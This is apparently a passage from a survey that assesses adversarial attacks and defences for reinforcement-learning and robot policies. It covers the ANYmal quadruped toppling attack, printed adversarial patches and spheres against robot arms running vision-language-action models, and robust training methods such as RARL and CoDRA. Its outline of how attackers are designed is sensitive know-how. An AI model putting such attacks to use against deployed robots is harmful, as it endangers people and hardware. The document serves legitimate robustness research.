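The exception matters most in Freeway, which robustness papers often use. The player moves a chicken across a busy road. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game as having three actions (up, down and doing nothing) and awarding one point each time the chicken reaches the top. Being hit by a car delays the chicken but doesn't end the game, so always going up works fairly well.

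Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), who introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, measured the score from repeating the single best action throughout each game, which requires no information from the screen. In Freeway this scored 21.0, higher than the 19.1 of the best learning algorithm they tried. Replacing 5% of the actions with random ones raised the score to 22.5.

These scores affect how to interpret the results of some defences. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports Freeway scores under a PGD attack with 30 gradient steps. The last row adds a policy that always takes the same action, which no attack on observations can affect.

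| Agent | ε = 10/255 | ε = 15/255 | ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN with SA regularisation | 19.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| DQN with RADIAL | 19.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| Always "up" | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Under attack, the agent with SA regularisation keeps about 60% of the 32 points that an unattacked DQN scores, while the ordinary agent scores zero. This makes the defended agent look very robust, but seeing the screen adds only about 11 points to a DQN's score (the difference between 32 and 21), and the defended agent loses all of them. Its score hardly changes as the attack budget doubles, and stays between 20.7 and 21.9 under three other attacks. The most likely explanation is that it goes up almost all the time when under attack, which could be checked by counting its button presses.

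The defence still helped, because the attack stopped the ordinary agent from scoring at all and couldn't stop the defended one. Going up whenever the screen is unreliable is also a good policy in Freeway, so the score doesn't show that the agent can still read an altered screen. The same policy would be a poor one in most other games. Being able to score in Freeway just by going up may also explain why the agents tested with CROP tolerated so much more noise there than in Pong.

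Repeating a single action works much less well in other games. The best constant action scores −21 in Pong (the worst possible result), 0 in Bank Heist and 900 in Road Runner. An agent that wins at Pong under attack must be getting useful information from the altered screen or, if the game has no sticky actions, replaying a memorised sequence.

### Which results survive

Researchers designed these tasks to compare learning algorithms, and a simple controller's fair return matters little for that purpose. SAC still beats the oscillators on four of the five tasks, and DQN beats the constant action in Freeway by about 11 points, so the tasks do reward agents that use feedback well. These results support the tasks more strongly as tests of learning than as tests of robustness, because the harm a false observation can do depends on how much the task requires accurate ones.

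The objection doesn't apply to successful observation attacks, since these can only succeed if the agent relies on its observations. But an agent can rely on observations it doesn't need, as SAC's useless sensor shows.

The objection also largely doesn't apply to tests with pushes or altered physics, because an open-loop controller has no protection against either. It doesn't apply to You Shall Not Pass either, where the masking test showed that the runner needs to watch its opponent.

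High returns under attack on Hopper and Freeway are the most doubtful of the results that papers present as evidence of a good defence. A fair test would report the best open-loop return next to the return under attack, which would take little compute. On HalfCheetah, Raffin and colleagues found their oscillators in two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC trained for 80 minutes.

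## Do attacks found in simulation work on physical robots?

Some attacks found in simulation also work on physical robots, but few experiments have measured how much of their effect remains. An attack computed in simulation can fail on hardware because the robot moves differently from its simulated copy, or because the altered input does not reach the policy in the form the attacker computed. An attacker who controls the robot's software avoids the second problem, and the most detailed test on a learned walking policy assumes such an attacker.

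### A quadruped that loses its balance on flat ground

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked the controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller was a hard target because it rarely fails in ordinary use. Its developers had trained it in simulation with domain randomisation, and a winning team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held underground. It has a memory and receives 208 height readings of the surrounding ground, along with readings from the robot's joint and body sensors.

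Shi and colleagues used PPO to train a second network in simulation to attack the frozen controller. The attacker can interfere in three ways.

| What the attacker changes | Largest change | Used on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steering command | 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis, 0.5 radians per second of turning | yes |
| Orientation that the policy observes | 3° each of roll, pitch and yaw | yes |
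| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons | no |

Shi and colleagues set the 3° limit by comparing the robot's own estimate of its orientation with a motion-capture system's estimate while the robot walked across a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°. Such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The team did not alter the joint-angle readings because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

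They also limited how fast the attacker could change each value, to a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a false orientation takes 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. A penalty on the attacker's weights kept its output smooth. Without the penalty, the attacker jumped between the two extremes, which real estimation errors don't do. The usual MuJoCo attacker has neither restriction.

With orientation errors of up to 3° and hostile steering commands, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on hardware. Shi and colleagues stopped the physical run just before the robot hit the ground, to protect the hardware. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and on hardware. The simulator therefore predicted a failed attack as well as a successful one, which is better evidence than a fall alone, since a robot can fall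 for many reasons.

In simulation, the attacker could not topple the robot within these limits using only commands, only errors in the robot's orientation estimate or only forces, but any two of these together were enough.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in ordinary operation is not negligible, but their measurements only partly support this. Natural errors reach the necessary size, but the attacker also chooses the direction and timing of the errors it introduces and combines them with harmful steering. The experiment therefore can't show how often the same combination would arise by accident.

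### Random pushes and human testers

To find out whether simpler methods would expose the same weaknesses, Shi and colleagues turned to a simpler policy with no camera or memory. In simulation, they told the robot to walk at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground and allowed pushes on its body of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They ran four standard push tests:

- a constant push of random size and direction,
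- random pushes that change every two seconds,
- pushes at full strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds,
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. The learned attacker could react to the robot's movements and change its push at every step, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two abilities. Another policy was trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood larger forces than a policy trained without them, but a learned attacker with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

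Shi and colleagues then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes and a joystick that controlled the pushes, the sideways speed and the turning speed. Three succeeded. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an attacker that couldn't observe the joints and could act only five times a second.

| | Average time before the fall | Average roll speed during the fall |
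|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 radians per second |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 radians per second |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 radians per second |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 s | 5.04 radians per second |

The slower attacker's success suggests that the attack doesn't require very rapid changes. The test is a poor measure of what people could do with practice, since the attacker had trained against this exact policy and the volunteers had five minutes. But it reflects how developers often test robots, by pushing them and watching what happens. A developer who relied on that method would probably have judged this policy safe.

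### Why an attacker that minimised the reward failed

Most attackers in the MuJoCo tests receive the agent's reward with the sign reversed. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the attacker made the robot track its commanded speed badly and use more torque, but never toppled it.

Developers of walking robots add many reward terms to shape the gait, such as penalties for high torque and for missing the commanded speed. A fall ends the episode, so the robot receives no further penalties. Suppose an attacked robot walks so badly that it receives −0.5 per step. Its return is −500 over 1,000 steps, but only −35 if it falls after 70 steps. An attacker that wants the lowest return should therefore keep the robot upright and walking badly.

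In Hopper and Walker2d, this conflict is much weaker because a fall also ends the survival bonus, so an attacker that minimises return learns to topple the robot. This link between low return and physical failure comes from those two reward functions and doesn't hold for robots in general. A policy could keep a high return against every return-minimising attacker and still be easy to knock over. Researchers who want to measure safety therefore need to count falls directly and train attackers to cause them.

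Shi and colleagues trained an attacker that loses a point for every step the robot survives. It also gets smaller rewards for tilting the robot's body, shaking it and pushing the joint torques past their limits. These rewards guide the attacker before it has caused its first fall. Training took 240 rounds with the full set of rewards and penalties, 720 without the torque reward, and 650 without the tilting and shaking rewards. When the researchers removed the survival penalty, the attacker failed, perhaps because it could then collect rewards indefinitely by shaking a robot that stayed up.

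Changing these weights also produced attackers with different goals. One made the robot's body hit its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor. Either attack could damage a physical robot, but a benchmark that reports only return might record both as a modest drop.

### Repairing the controller

Shi and colleagues next used the attacker to improve the ANYmal controller. They continued training it in simulation, where a robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because robots that are attacked too often become overcautious.

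New attackers could not topple a robot running the repaired policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot running this policy also stayed up while an operator disturbed it further. The repair hardly changed how well the robot followed its commands. Across four simulated terrains, the average speed error changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose slightly on two terrains and fell on the other two.

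The repaired robot also did better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. Nobody had optimised these surfaces to make it fall, so the benefit extended beyond the attacks seen in training.

The repaired policy may still have weaknesses. In an earlier experiment on the simpler policy, Shi and colleagues let the first attacker push the robot towards only one side. They trained the policy to withstand those pushes, but a new attacker toppled it by pushing the other way. Each training run also tends to settle on one strategy, so a repair may cover only the weaknesses that the attackers found.

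### What the ANYmal test leaves open

Shi and colleagues tested only one physical robot model and don't report how many times they ran each attack on it. A single run at 3° and another at 2° would show that the attack can transfer, but not that the boundary always lies between those angles. For safety, they attacked the physical robot only on flat ground. Other terrain may be more dangerous, because in simulation an attacker that could observe the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it.

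The researchers tested pushes on the feet and body only in simulation because they couldn't reproduce chosen forces accurately on the robot. They also didn't alter the 208 height readings, although these are the largest part of the policy's input. The test changed orientation estimates and steering commands in the robot's software, so it doesn't show that anyone could cause the same errors by interfering with the sensors from outside.

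Replacing the learned neural network policy with a conventional controller would not necessarily remove the weakness. In simulation, Shi and colleagues also toppled a Unitree A1 quadruped that used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements with an explicit physical model.

Later work has added little evidence from hardware. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) both train attackers against the ANYmal quadruped in the RaiSim physics simulator. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) relies on Shi and colleagues for its quantitative evidence. It also suggests that an attacker could watch a robot's stride on video and attack when its support is weakest, which would require much less access.

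### Printed patches and a toy robot

An attack that uses a printed pattern requires no access to the robot's software while it is running, but the pattern has to work despite the changes introduced by the printer, the lighting and the camera. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a printed pattern on an Anki Vector, a small robot that moved around a closed playground. A DQN policy received the robot's camera images and chose between going forward, turning left and turning right. The policy earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for a collision.

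To make the patch, they picked the action a′ that the policy considered worst for a given image. They then searched for an altered image x′ that would make the policy choose it under many conditions:

minimise over x′ the sum over i and j of L(π(Tⱼ(Kᵢ(x′))), a′)

Here Kᵢ keeps a random rectangle of the altered image and uses the original image everywhere else. Tⱼ then randomly changes the brightness, contrast and rotation. L is low when the policy chooses a′. These variations matter because a printer can't reproduce every colour, a camera adds noise and nobody can mount a patch at exactly the intended angle.

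The researchers made one patch using the policy's weights and another using only its outputs. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering the value of one pixel at a time and recording how the output changes. For an 84 by 84 image, this takes 14,112 queries. Pan and colleagues reduced the number of queries by testing random pixels first and then the neighbours of the most influential ones. On images from a driving simulator, about 6,000 queries worked almost as well as the full set.

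They mounted the printed patches in five positions and placed the robot at 50 viewing angles, up to 60° to either side. The table gives the attack success rates over all angles.

| Patch position | With the policy's weights | With only its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The attacker did 4 to 10 percentage points worse without access to the weights and more than 20 points worse when the patch was moved to the left, so placement mattered more than knowledge of the network.

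These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. If success means that the policy chose the target action, a policy choosing at random among its three actions would succeed 33% of the time. The patches in front did better than that, but those on the left and right could have worked just by confusing the policy. Pan and colleagues report no test with a random pattern, which would show whether confusion explains those results. They also give no rate for the same patch added digitally, so readers cannot calculate how much printing reduced the success rate. The result is evidence that a printed attack can work, but because they describe no simulator for this task, it is not evidence that an attack built in simulation transfers to a physical robot.

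They consider altered physics a more realistic threat than altered observations, because an attacker can change a road without touching the software. They tested that attack only in simulation, changing body masses and road surfaces by up to 10%.

### Robot arms

Recent hardware tests mostly use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about whether attacks transfer from simulation to hardware than about reinforcement learning.

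Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after figures in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They designed a coloured pattern for a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres that makes a robot arm fail when the sphere is in its workspace. They had no access to the models' gradients, so they changed all the colours slightly in a random direction, ran the task, ran it again with the opposite change, and moved the pattern towards whichever did more damage. At two episodes per round, 500 rounds for each of 26 pairs of model and task come to about 26,000 attacked episodes. A physical robot would need 18 days of non-stop running to complete them at one minute each, which is why attackers want a simulator.

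They then 3D-printed the sphere and tested it on a two-armed Aloha robot with five of the original tasks. The table compares average success rates on those tasks. The simulated averages were calculated from the individual results in the simulator's uncluttered scenes.

| Model and setting | Without the sphere | With the sphere | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
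| RDT, robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| Pi0, simulation | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| Pi0, robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

Yang and colleagues compare the drops in success rate in percentage points and report that about 82% of the effect transferred. But the models were already less successful on the physical robot before the attack. As a share of the tasks they completed without the attack, the loss was slightly larger on the physical robot than in simulation.

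Yang and colleagues don't say how many physical trials they ran, so the small differences in that result may be due to chance. They also don't report testing a plain sphere, which might disturb the models simply because it is unfamiliar.

The missing control could matter a lot. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a 25-centimetre square patch under an object that a simulated arm had to handle. On the model they used to design their two optimised patches, an unoptimised random patch cut the average success rate from 95.5% to 62.3%, and the better optimised patch cut it to 32.5%. More than half of the drop came from having any such patch there. On four other models, the random patch lowered success by only 7 to 17 points, while the optimised patches lowered it by 46 to 69. The researchers also printed both optimised patches and report that each disrupted a physical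 robot, but they put the numbers in a supplement.

An attack that makes a robot do something specific is easier to distinguish from ordinary confusion. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), an SO-101 arm was instructed to pick up a toy bee, while a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. The arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials without a patch. It picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the paper's new patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch from an existing method. This is convincing evidence that patches can redirect the arm, but not that the new method is better, because a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if the two were equally effective. Both success rates come from the physical robot, so they don't measure how much effectiveness, if any, the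 attacks lost in transfer from simulation.

Physical robots can also be harder to disturb than simulated ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) points out that a real arm's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for bad decisions. Its patches still caused failures in all three physical trials, wherever the researchers placed them. Three trials are too few to conclude that placement doesn't matter on hardware, especially since it mattered a lot in the larger simulated tests of *One Patch, Many Policies*.

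### Humanoids, drones and cars

An attacker trained in simulation can help train a humanoid robot without being used on hardware. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against simulated policies for the Unitree G1. The attacker can falsify the policy's observations and alter its actions, but it is penalized for every step on which it interferes, so it learns to wait for moments when the robot is unstable. The researchers removed the attacker before running the policies on the physical robot. Their hardware tests are therefore evidence about the trained policies, and don't show whether the attacks would have toppled a real G1.

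*FlyTrap* (2025) convincingly demonstrates a physical attack on drones, but its target isn't a reinforcement-learning policy. It attacks the camera software that lets a drone follow a person by tracking an object in a picture, and tries to draw the drone closer. The paper reports ten flights with each of three consumer models, and shows one attack that ended with the drone in a net and another that ended in a crash. The tests on commercial drones didn't use the parts of the method designed for software whose internals the attacker knows, so they don't measure how much of an optimised attack's effect remains after transfer.

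*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses when to jam a drone's signals. The attacker made the drone fail in every test, even when it had only noisy estimates of the drone's position and no information about the drone's speed. The paper calls the method deployable under realistic conditions, but both the drone and the noise are simulated. Random errors added to the attacker's measurements may not reproduce the delays, radio interference or unexpected movements of an actual flight.

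In driving research, an attack labelled "physical" may have been tested only in simulation. The survey by Li and colleagues labels 14 attacks on visual perception as physical. It lists only the CARLA driving simulator or the Unreal game engine as the test data for four of them, and it lists "real-world data" for another four. Here, "physical" means that the attack changes an object in the scene, which may be virtual, instead of the pixels of an image. These attacks also target components such as object detectors. Misleading a detector doesn't show that a complete car would crash, because the car may have other sensors or may recover when the object looks different a moment later.

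### When transfer has worked

The successful cases have some conditions in common. The policy worked on the physical robot before anyone attacked it, which is essential for a meaningful test. The SAC controller that Raffin and colleagues moved to their quadruped kept only 5% of its simulated speed, so an attack would have had almost nothing left to disrupt. ANYmal's controller had already worked outdoors, and the robot's simulated and physical movements were similar enough for the attacker's timing to remain useful.

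The ANYmal attack also avoided the hardest part of transfer, because a false tilt of 3° is the same input to the network in a simulator and on a robot. The remaining uncertainty was how the robot's body would respond. A pattern printed on paper is harder to transfer because the printer, the lens and changing light can alter it before it reaches the network.

The printed attacks dealt with this by varying the colour, brightness or angle of the patches and spheres described above during their design, so that they did not depend on one exact image. It also helps if an object stays in view. In simulation, the sphere lowered RDT's success in the simpler scenes by 32 points when three cameras could see it and by 16 when only one could. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to exploit something that looks similar in simulation and reality. It used real photographs to make patches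 that resemble a robot arm, then tested them in simulation, the reverse of the usual direction. They transferred about three times as well as earlier patches.

These conditions are a pattern seen in a handful of experiments and have not been tested as a rule. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that transferred than one that didn't, so the published cases probably overstate how often transfer succeeds. None of these experiments tested a physical robot against the Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD attackers used to produce the usual MuJoCo scores, or against a physical opponent performing a learned routine like those in Kick and Defend.

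A developer who uses simulation to approve a robot needs to know whether an attack that fails in simulation will also fail on hardware. The only direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, whose 2° attack failed in both settings, as did their attacks of up to 5° on the repaired policy. Smoothed movements might make other physical robots safer than their simulated copies, but motors that respond late or feet that slip more than expected could make them easier to topple.

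## Do defences that raise simulated scores help on real control tasks?

Defences help most against the kind of disturbance used in training, and the few tests on physical robots have given mixed results. A defence might help a robot withstand the same attack on hardware as in simulation, withstand other attacks, or cope better with ordinary changes such as a worn motor, a wet floor or poor light. It can do any one of these without the others. For example, a robot that tolerates false joint readings can still slip on a wet floor.

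### Training against a hostile force

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prepare simulated robots for changes in mass and friction by having a second network push them during training. The method, known as RARL, is a zero-sum game between the robot's policy π and an adversary ν:

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

J is the robot's expected return when the adversary chooses a force at every step. The robot observes its true state, so this is not an observation attack. The robot trains against a frozen adversary for a while, then the adversary trains against the frozen robot, and the cycle repeats. The experimenter limits the force, because a strong enough adversary could always stop the robot from doing its task.

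A force can stand in for a change in mass or friction because it can have the same effect on a body's motion. If a torso carries an extra mass Δm while accelerating upwards at a rate a, it moves as if its mass were unchanged and an extra force of Δm(g + a) pulled it down, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One extra kilogram on a torso at constant height therefore acts like a downward force of 9.8 newtons. Lower friction acts like a force on the foot in the direction of the slip.

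Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO, all at the standard mass and friction, then varied mass and friction in testing. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies earned more reward for most combinations of the two. The paper presents these results only as charts. On Hopper, the adversary pushed the foot during training, while the test changed the mass of the torso, so RARL also helped with a disturbance that was absent from training. The friction result is less surprising, because the Hopper adversary had learned to reduce the foot's grip.

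RARL did not substantially lower scores in simulations without disturbances. Its best policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best policy from ordinary training, and 3,590 on Hopper, compared with 3,614. But the experiment had no physical robot. Its only baseline was ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether a learned adversary works better than varying mass and friction at random.

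### What the successors found outside their training range

Later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, 2020) found that training against a single adversary did not consistently protect policies against changed physics, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the trained policies. Training against adversaries picked at random from a population worked better, and about as well as domain randomisation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also trained policies against several adversaries, with mass and friction fixed. The policies coped better with other masses and friction levels when only the most harmful adversaries kept learning.

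Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, changed the adversary's goal instead. Their method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise a ratio:

(discounted cost to the robot) / (discounted sum of squared forces)

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the robot's cost more than quadruples. This discourages the adversary from relying on large forces, which can prevent the robot from learning anything.

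CoDRA was tested on two MuJoCo tasks in which a cart balances one pendulum or two linked ones, with 20 training runs per method. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) for the single pendulum. CoDRA and RARL were trained with forces of at most 2.5. The test force was constant, not chosen by an attacker.

| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
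| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses, a form of domain randomisation, gave the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under a large force. Its training range covered all the test masses but included no forces. Training with random forces did worst when the masses changed. Ordinary training was nearly the best under the large force, so none of the defences helped much there.

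CoDRA did much better on the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode. At a force of 4, within its training limit of 5, it fell in 8% of episodes, while the other methods in the main comparison fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, outside its training range, the others fell in 87% to 100% of episodes and CoDRA fell in 78%, which is still too often to be of much use. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of link masses. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

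Attacks on motor commands raise the same problem of range. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can change each command by at most ε. Like WocaR-RL, the paper's method trains a second Q-network to estimate the return if the attacker does its worst at every later step. The policy learns to increase a weighted mixture of this estimate and the ordinary one. Of the policies tested on Walker2d against attacks of strength 0.2, those trained with ε between 0.20 and 0.25 did best. A developer who doesn't know how strong the real disturbances will be can't choose ε this way.

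### A person-following robot

The clearest hardware evidence against robust training is in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). The study uses a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns 541 laser-scanner distance readings into one of seven driving commands.

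They trained three versions of the gesture network. One was trained on ordinary images, and the other two on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, with each pixel's brightness changed by at most one step for one network and two steps for the other. In seven physical scenarios, the ordinary network and the one-step network each misclassified two gestures in a way that changed what the robot was doing. The two-step network misclassified 18, although a person can't see a two-step change.

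For the driving network they wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into something directly in front of it. They wrote down sets of scanner readings that mean "obstacle within 20 centimetres" and penalised the network for the worst command it could give anywhere in those sets:

average loss on recorded data + λ · average over the sets of the largest loss within each set

They computed an upper bound on the largest loss, so a low enough bound proves that the network never drives forward on those readings. Stricter levels covered more readings.

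| Driving network | Accuracy on held-out data | Physical scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1: three neighbouring readings under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2: one reading under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3: as level 2, with a wider range for the other readings | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. This attack could not work on the guaranteed networks, but they failed at tasks such as driving down a narrow hallway. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee rules out choosing "forward".

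No one attacked the robot in these scenarios, so they measure how much the defences impair it in ordinary use and can't show any benefit under attack. The driving result also partly reflects the choice to train a safety rule into the network. A few lines of code that block "forward" whenever a reading is under 20 centimetres would give the same guarantee without retraining.

### Does the loss outweigh the gain by an order of magnitude?

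In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy. They trained 456 models on the two earlier tasks and a driving task, using larger networks, vision transformers and improved forms of adversarial training. They concluded that the loss still outweighed the improvement in robustness by an order of magnitude.

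The driving results give reason for pessimism about adversarial training. Networks learned to steer from recordings of a human driver, then drove in a simulator built from real driving data. Most of the networks trained without adversarial perturbations completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. Networks trained against large perturbations could not drive safely, whatever their design. In autumn and at night, which none of the networks had seen in training, no adversarially trained network drove adequately, and the ordinary ones drove best.

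The gesture results are more favourable. The table shows accuracy on newly collected images meant to resemble real use, and on held-out images that an attacker alters by up to eight brightness steps per pixel.

| Network and training | New images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial | 88.9% | 89.7% |

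The adversarial version in the last row also trained with harmful noise in its weights. Compared with the best ordinary network, it lost about 5 percentage points on new images and gained about 89 under attack. The paper's introduction uses "order of magnitude" to compare the total loss from adversarial training with the few points that newer techniques usually add, and that use is easier to defend.

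A small loss of accuracy can still matter. Lechner and colleagues judge from the earlier physical tests that the robot needs a gesture accuracy above 90%, which the adversarial network just misses. For the laser-guided driving network, they consider 80% necessary. The ordinary version reached 85.2%, but the widest version with a level 1 guarantee reached 78.7%. These later figures come from recorded data, not from new runs on the robot.

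All the networks in both studies learned by supervised learning, from recorded inputs paired with correct answers, and none learned from rewards. This limits what the studies show about reinforcement learning, because a supervised network can respond to an attack only by giving a better answer to each input. A reinforcement learning agent can also change where it goes, and might keep further from walls so that a wrong command does less harm. Its defences could therefore reduce performance less, but they could also reduce it more, since an agent that keeps failing under attack collects little useful experience.

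### Defended Atari agents and ordinary image changes

The evidence on ordinary image changes in Atari comes mainly from one researcher. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the brightness and contrast of the games' images, blurred, rotated and shifted them, tilted their perspective and added compression errors. None of these changes requires knowledge of the agent. A separate image network, whose similarity scores roughly match people's judgements, measured how different each altered image looked from the original.

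Small changes of this kind ruined the play of agents that had apparently received ordinary training. In Pong, shifting the picture by one or two pixels in each direction gave a score of −21, the worst possible, and rotating it by 3° gave −20.6. In Bank Heist, the agent scored 2 points when the picture was rotated by 1.4°, compared with 15 under a computed attack. By the image network's measure, both rotations altered the picture less than the computed attacks did.

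Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained with SA regularisation, which penalises a policy for reacting to tiny changes in its input. As brightness, contrast, rotation or compression errors increased, the defended agents lost more of their performance than the ordinary ones. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no table of scores.

The defended agents had trained against much smaller changes, usually at most one brightness step per pixel. The brightness change in Pong multiplied every pixel value by 1.7 and added 40, so even a black pixel moved by 40 steps. Shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of the ball white. Failure under such changes is consistent with the defence's claim about small perturbations, but it contradicts any broader claim that the agent sees better.

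This explains why the defence might not help, but not why it would do harm. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's 2024 summary of the same research, reports a finding that may explain the harm. Perturbations computed against defended agents were concentrated in low frequencies, meaning broad, smooth changes across the picture. If SA regularisation makes an agent less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to broad patterns, a change in brightness would affect it more.

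The summary also reports that Korkmaz computed a perturbation on an ordinary agent and applied it to a defended one playing the same game. On a scale where 1 is a complete loss of performance, the damage was 1.0 in Pong, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 0.40 in Road Runner, while random noise caused at most 0.06. The summary doesn't give the size of the perturbations, so it's unclear whether they were larger than the defence was designed to withstand.

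Schott and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They argue, without an experiment, that training on altered pixels teaches an agent to rely on features that matter for the task instead of superficial ones. The 2022 driving results are consistent with Korkmaz, since the adversarially trained networks did worst in unfamiliar seasons and light. The gesture task gives some support to Schott and colleagues. The large vision transformer scored 89.9% on new images after training with one-step perturbations and 85.9% after ordinary training. But with five training runs each, the difference could be due to chance, and neither network was trained by reinforcement learning.

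### Where robust training has helped physical machines

The best positive example is the repaired ANYmal controller, which became more resistant to attack and to slippery or soft ground. Pinto and colleagues cite an earlier example, a 2016 study in which an adversary improved a robot's grasp, though both networks in that study learned by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

Domain randomisation has a longer record in practice, including in ANYmal's original controller. The SAC controller that failed on Raffin and colleagues' quadruped was trained without it, but the robots and training methods differed too much to tell how much randomisation contributed. The attacks on ANYmal also showed that randomisation does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

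### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the disturbances used in training. ANYmal's attacker made the robot stumble, and learning to recover from a stumble also helps on a wet floor. Learning to ignore a one-step change in each pixel doesn't prepare a policy for a rotated picture in the same way. In the pendulum tests, training with random masses prepared the policy for new masses but not for forces.

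The size of the perturbations used in training also matters. The gesture network lost little performance when it trained against perturbations of one step, but a great deal when it trained against perturbations of two steps. Too many attacks during training can also do harm, so Shi and colleagues kept them rare when they repaired ANYmal's controller.

The third factor is how much nominal return the defence gives up. Suppose a defence lowers the nominal return by L and raises the attacked return by G, both positive, and a share p of episodes is under attack. The defence raises the average return only if

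p > L / (L + G)

Nie and colleagues compared their method with two earlier defences that train the policy alongside an attacker that targets its commands. For each test, they reported the better of those two defences' scores. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest of their attacks.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 3,155 → 621 | 9,745 → 2,941 |
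| Earlier defences | 2,865 → 806 | 1,461 → 676 |
| Method of Nie and colleagues | 3,618 → 914 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

On Hopper, the earlier defences lower the return by 290 points without an attack and raise it by 185 under attack, so they improve the average return only if more than 61% of episodes are attacked. On HalfCheetah they do worse than ordinary training with or without an attack. For the gesture networks, the same formula, with accuracy in place of return, gives a threshold of about 5.5%, although the two accuracies come from different sets of images. The formula weights all losses equally, so an owner who fears one serious accident more than many small delays has reason to accept a defence that lowers performance more when there is no attack.

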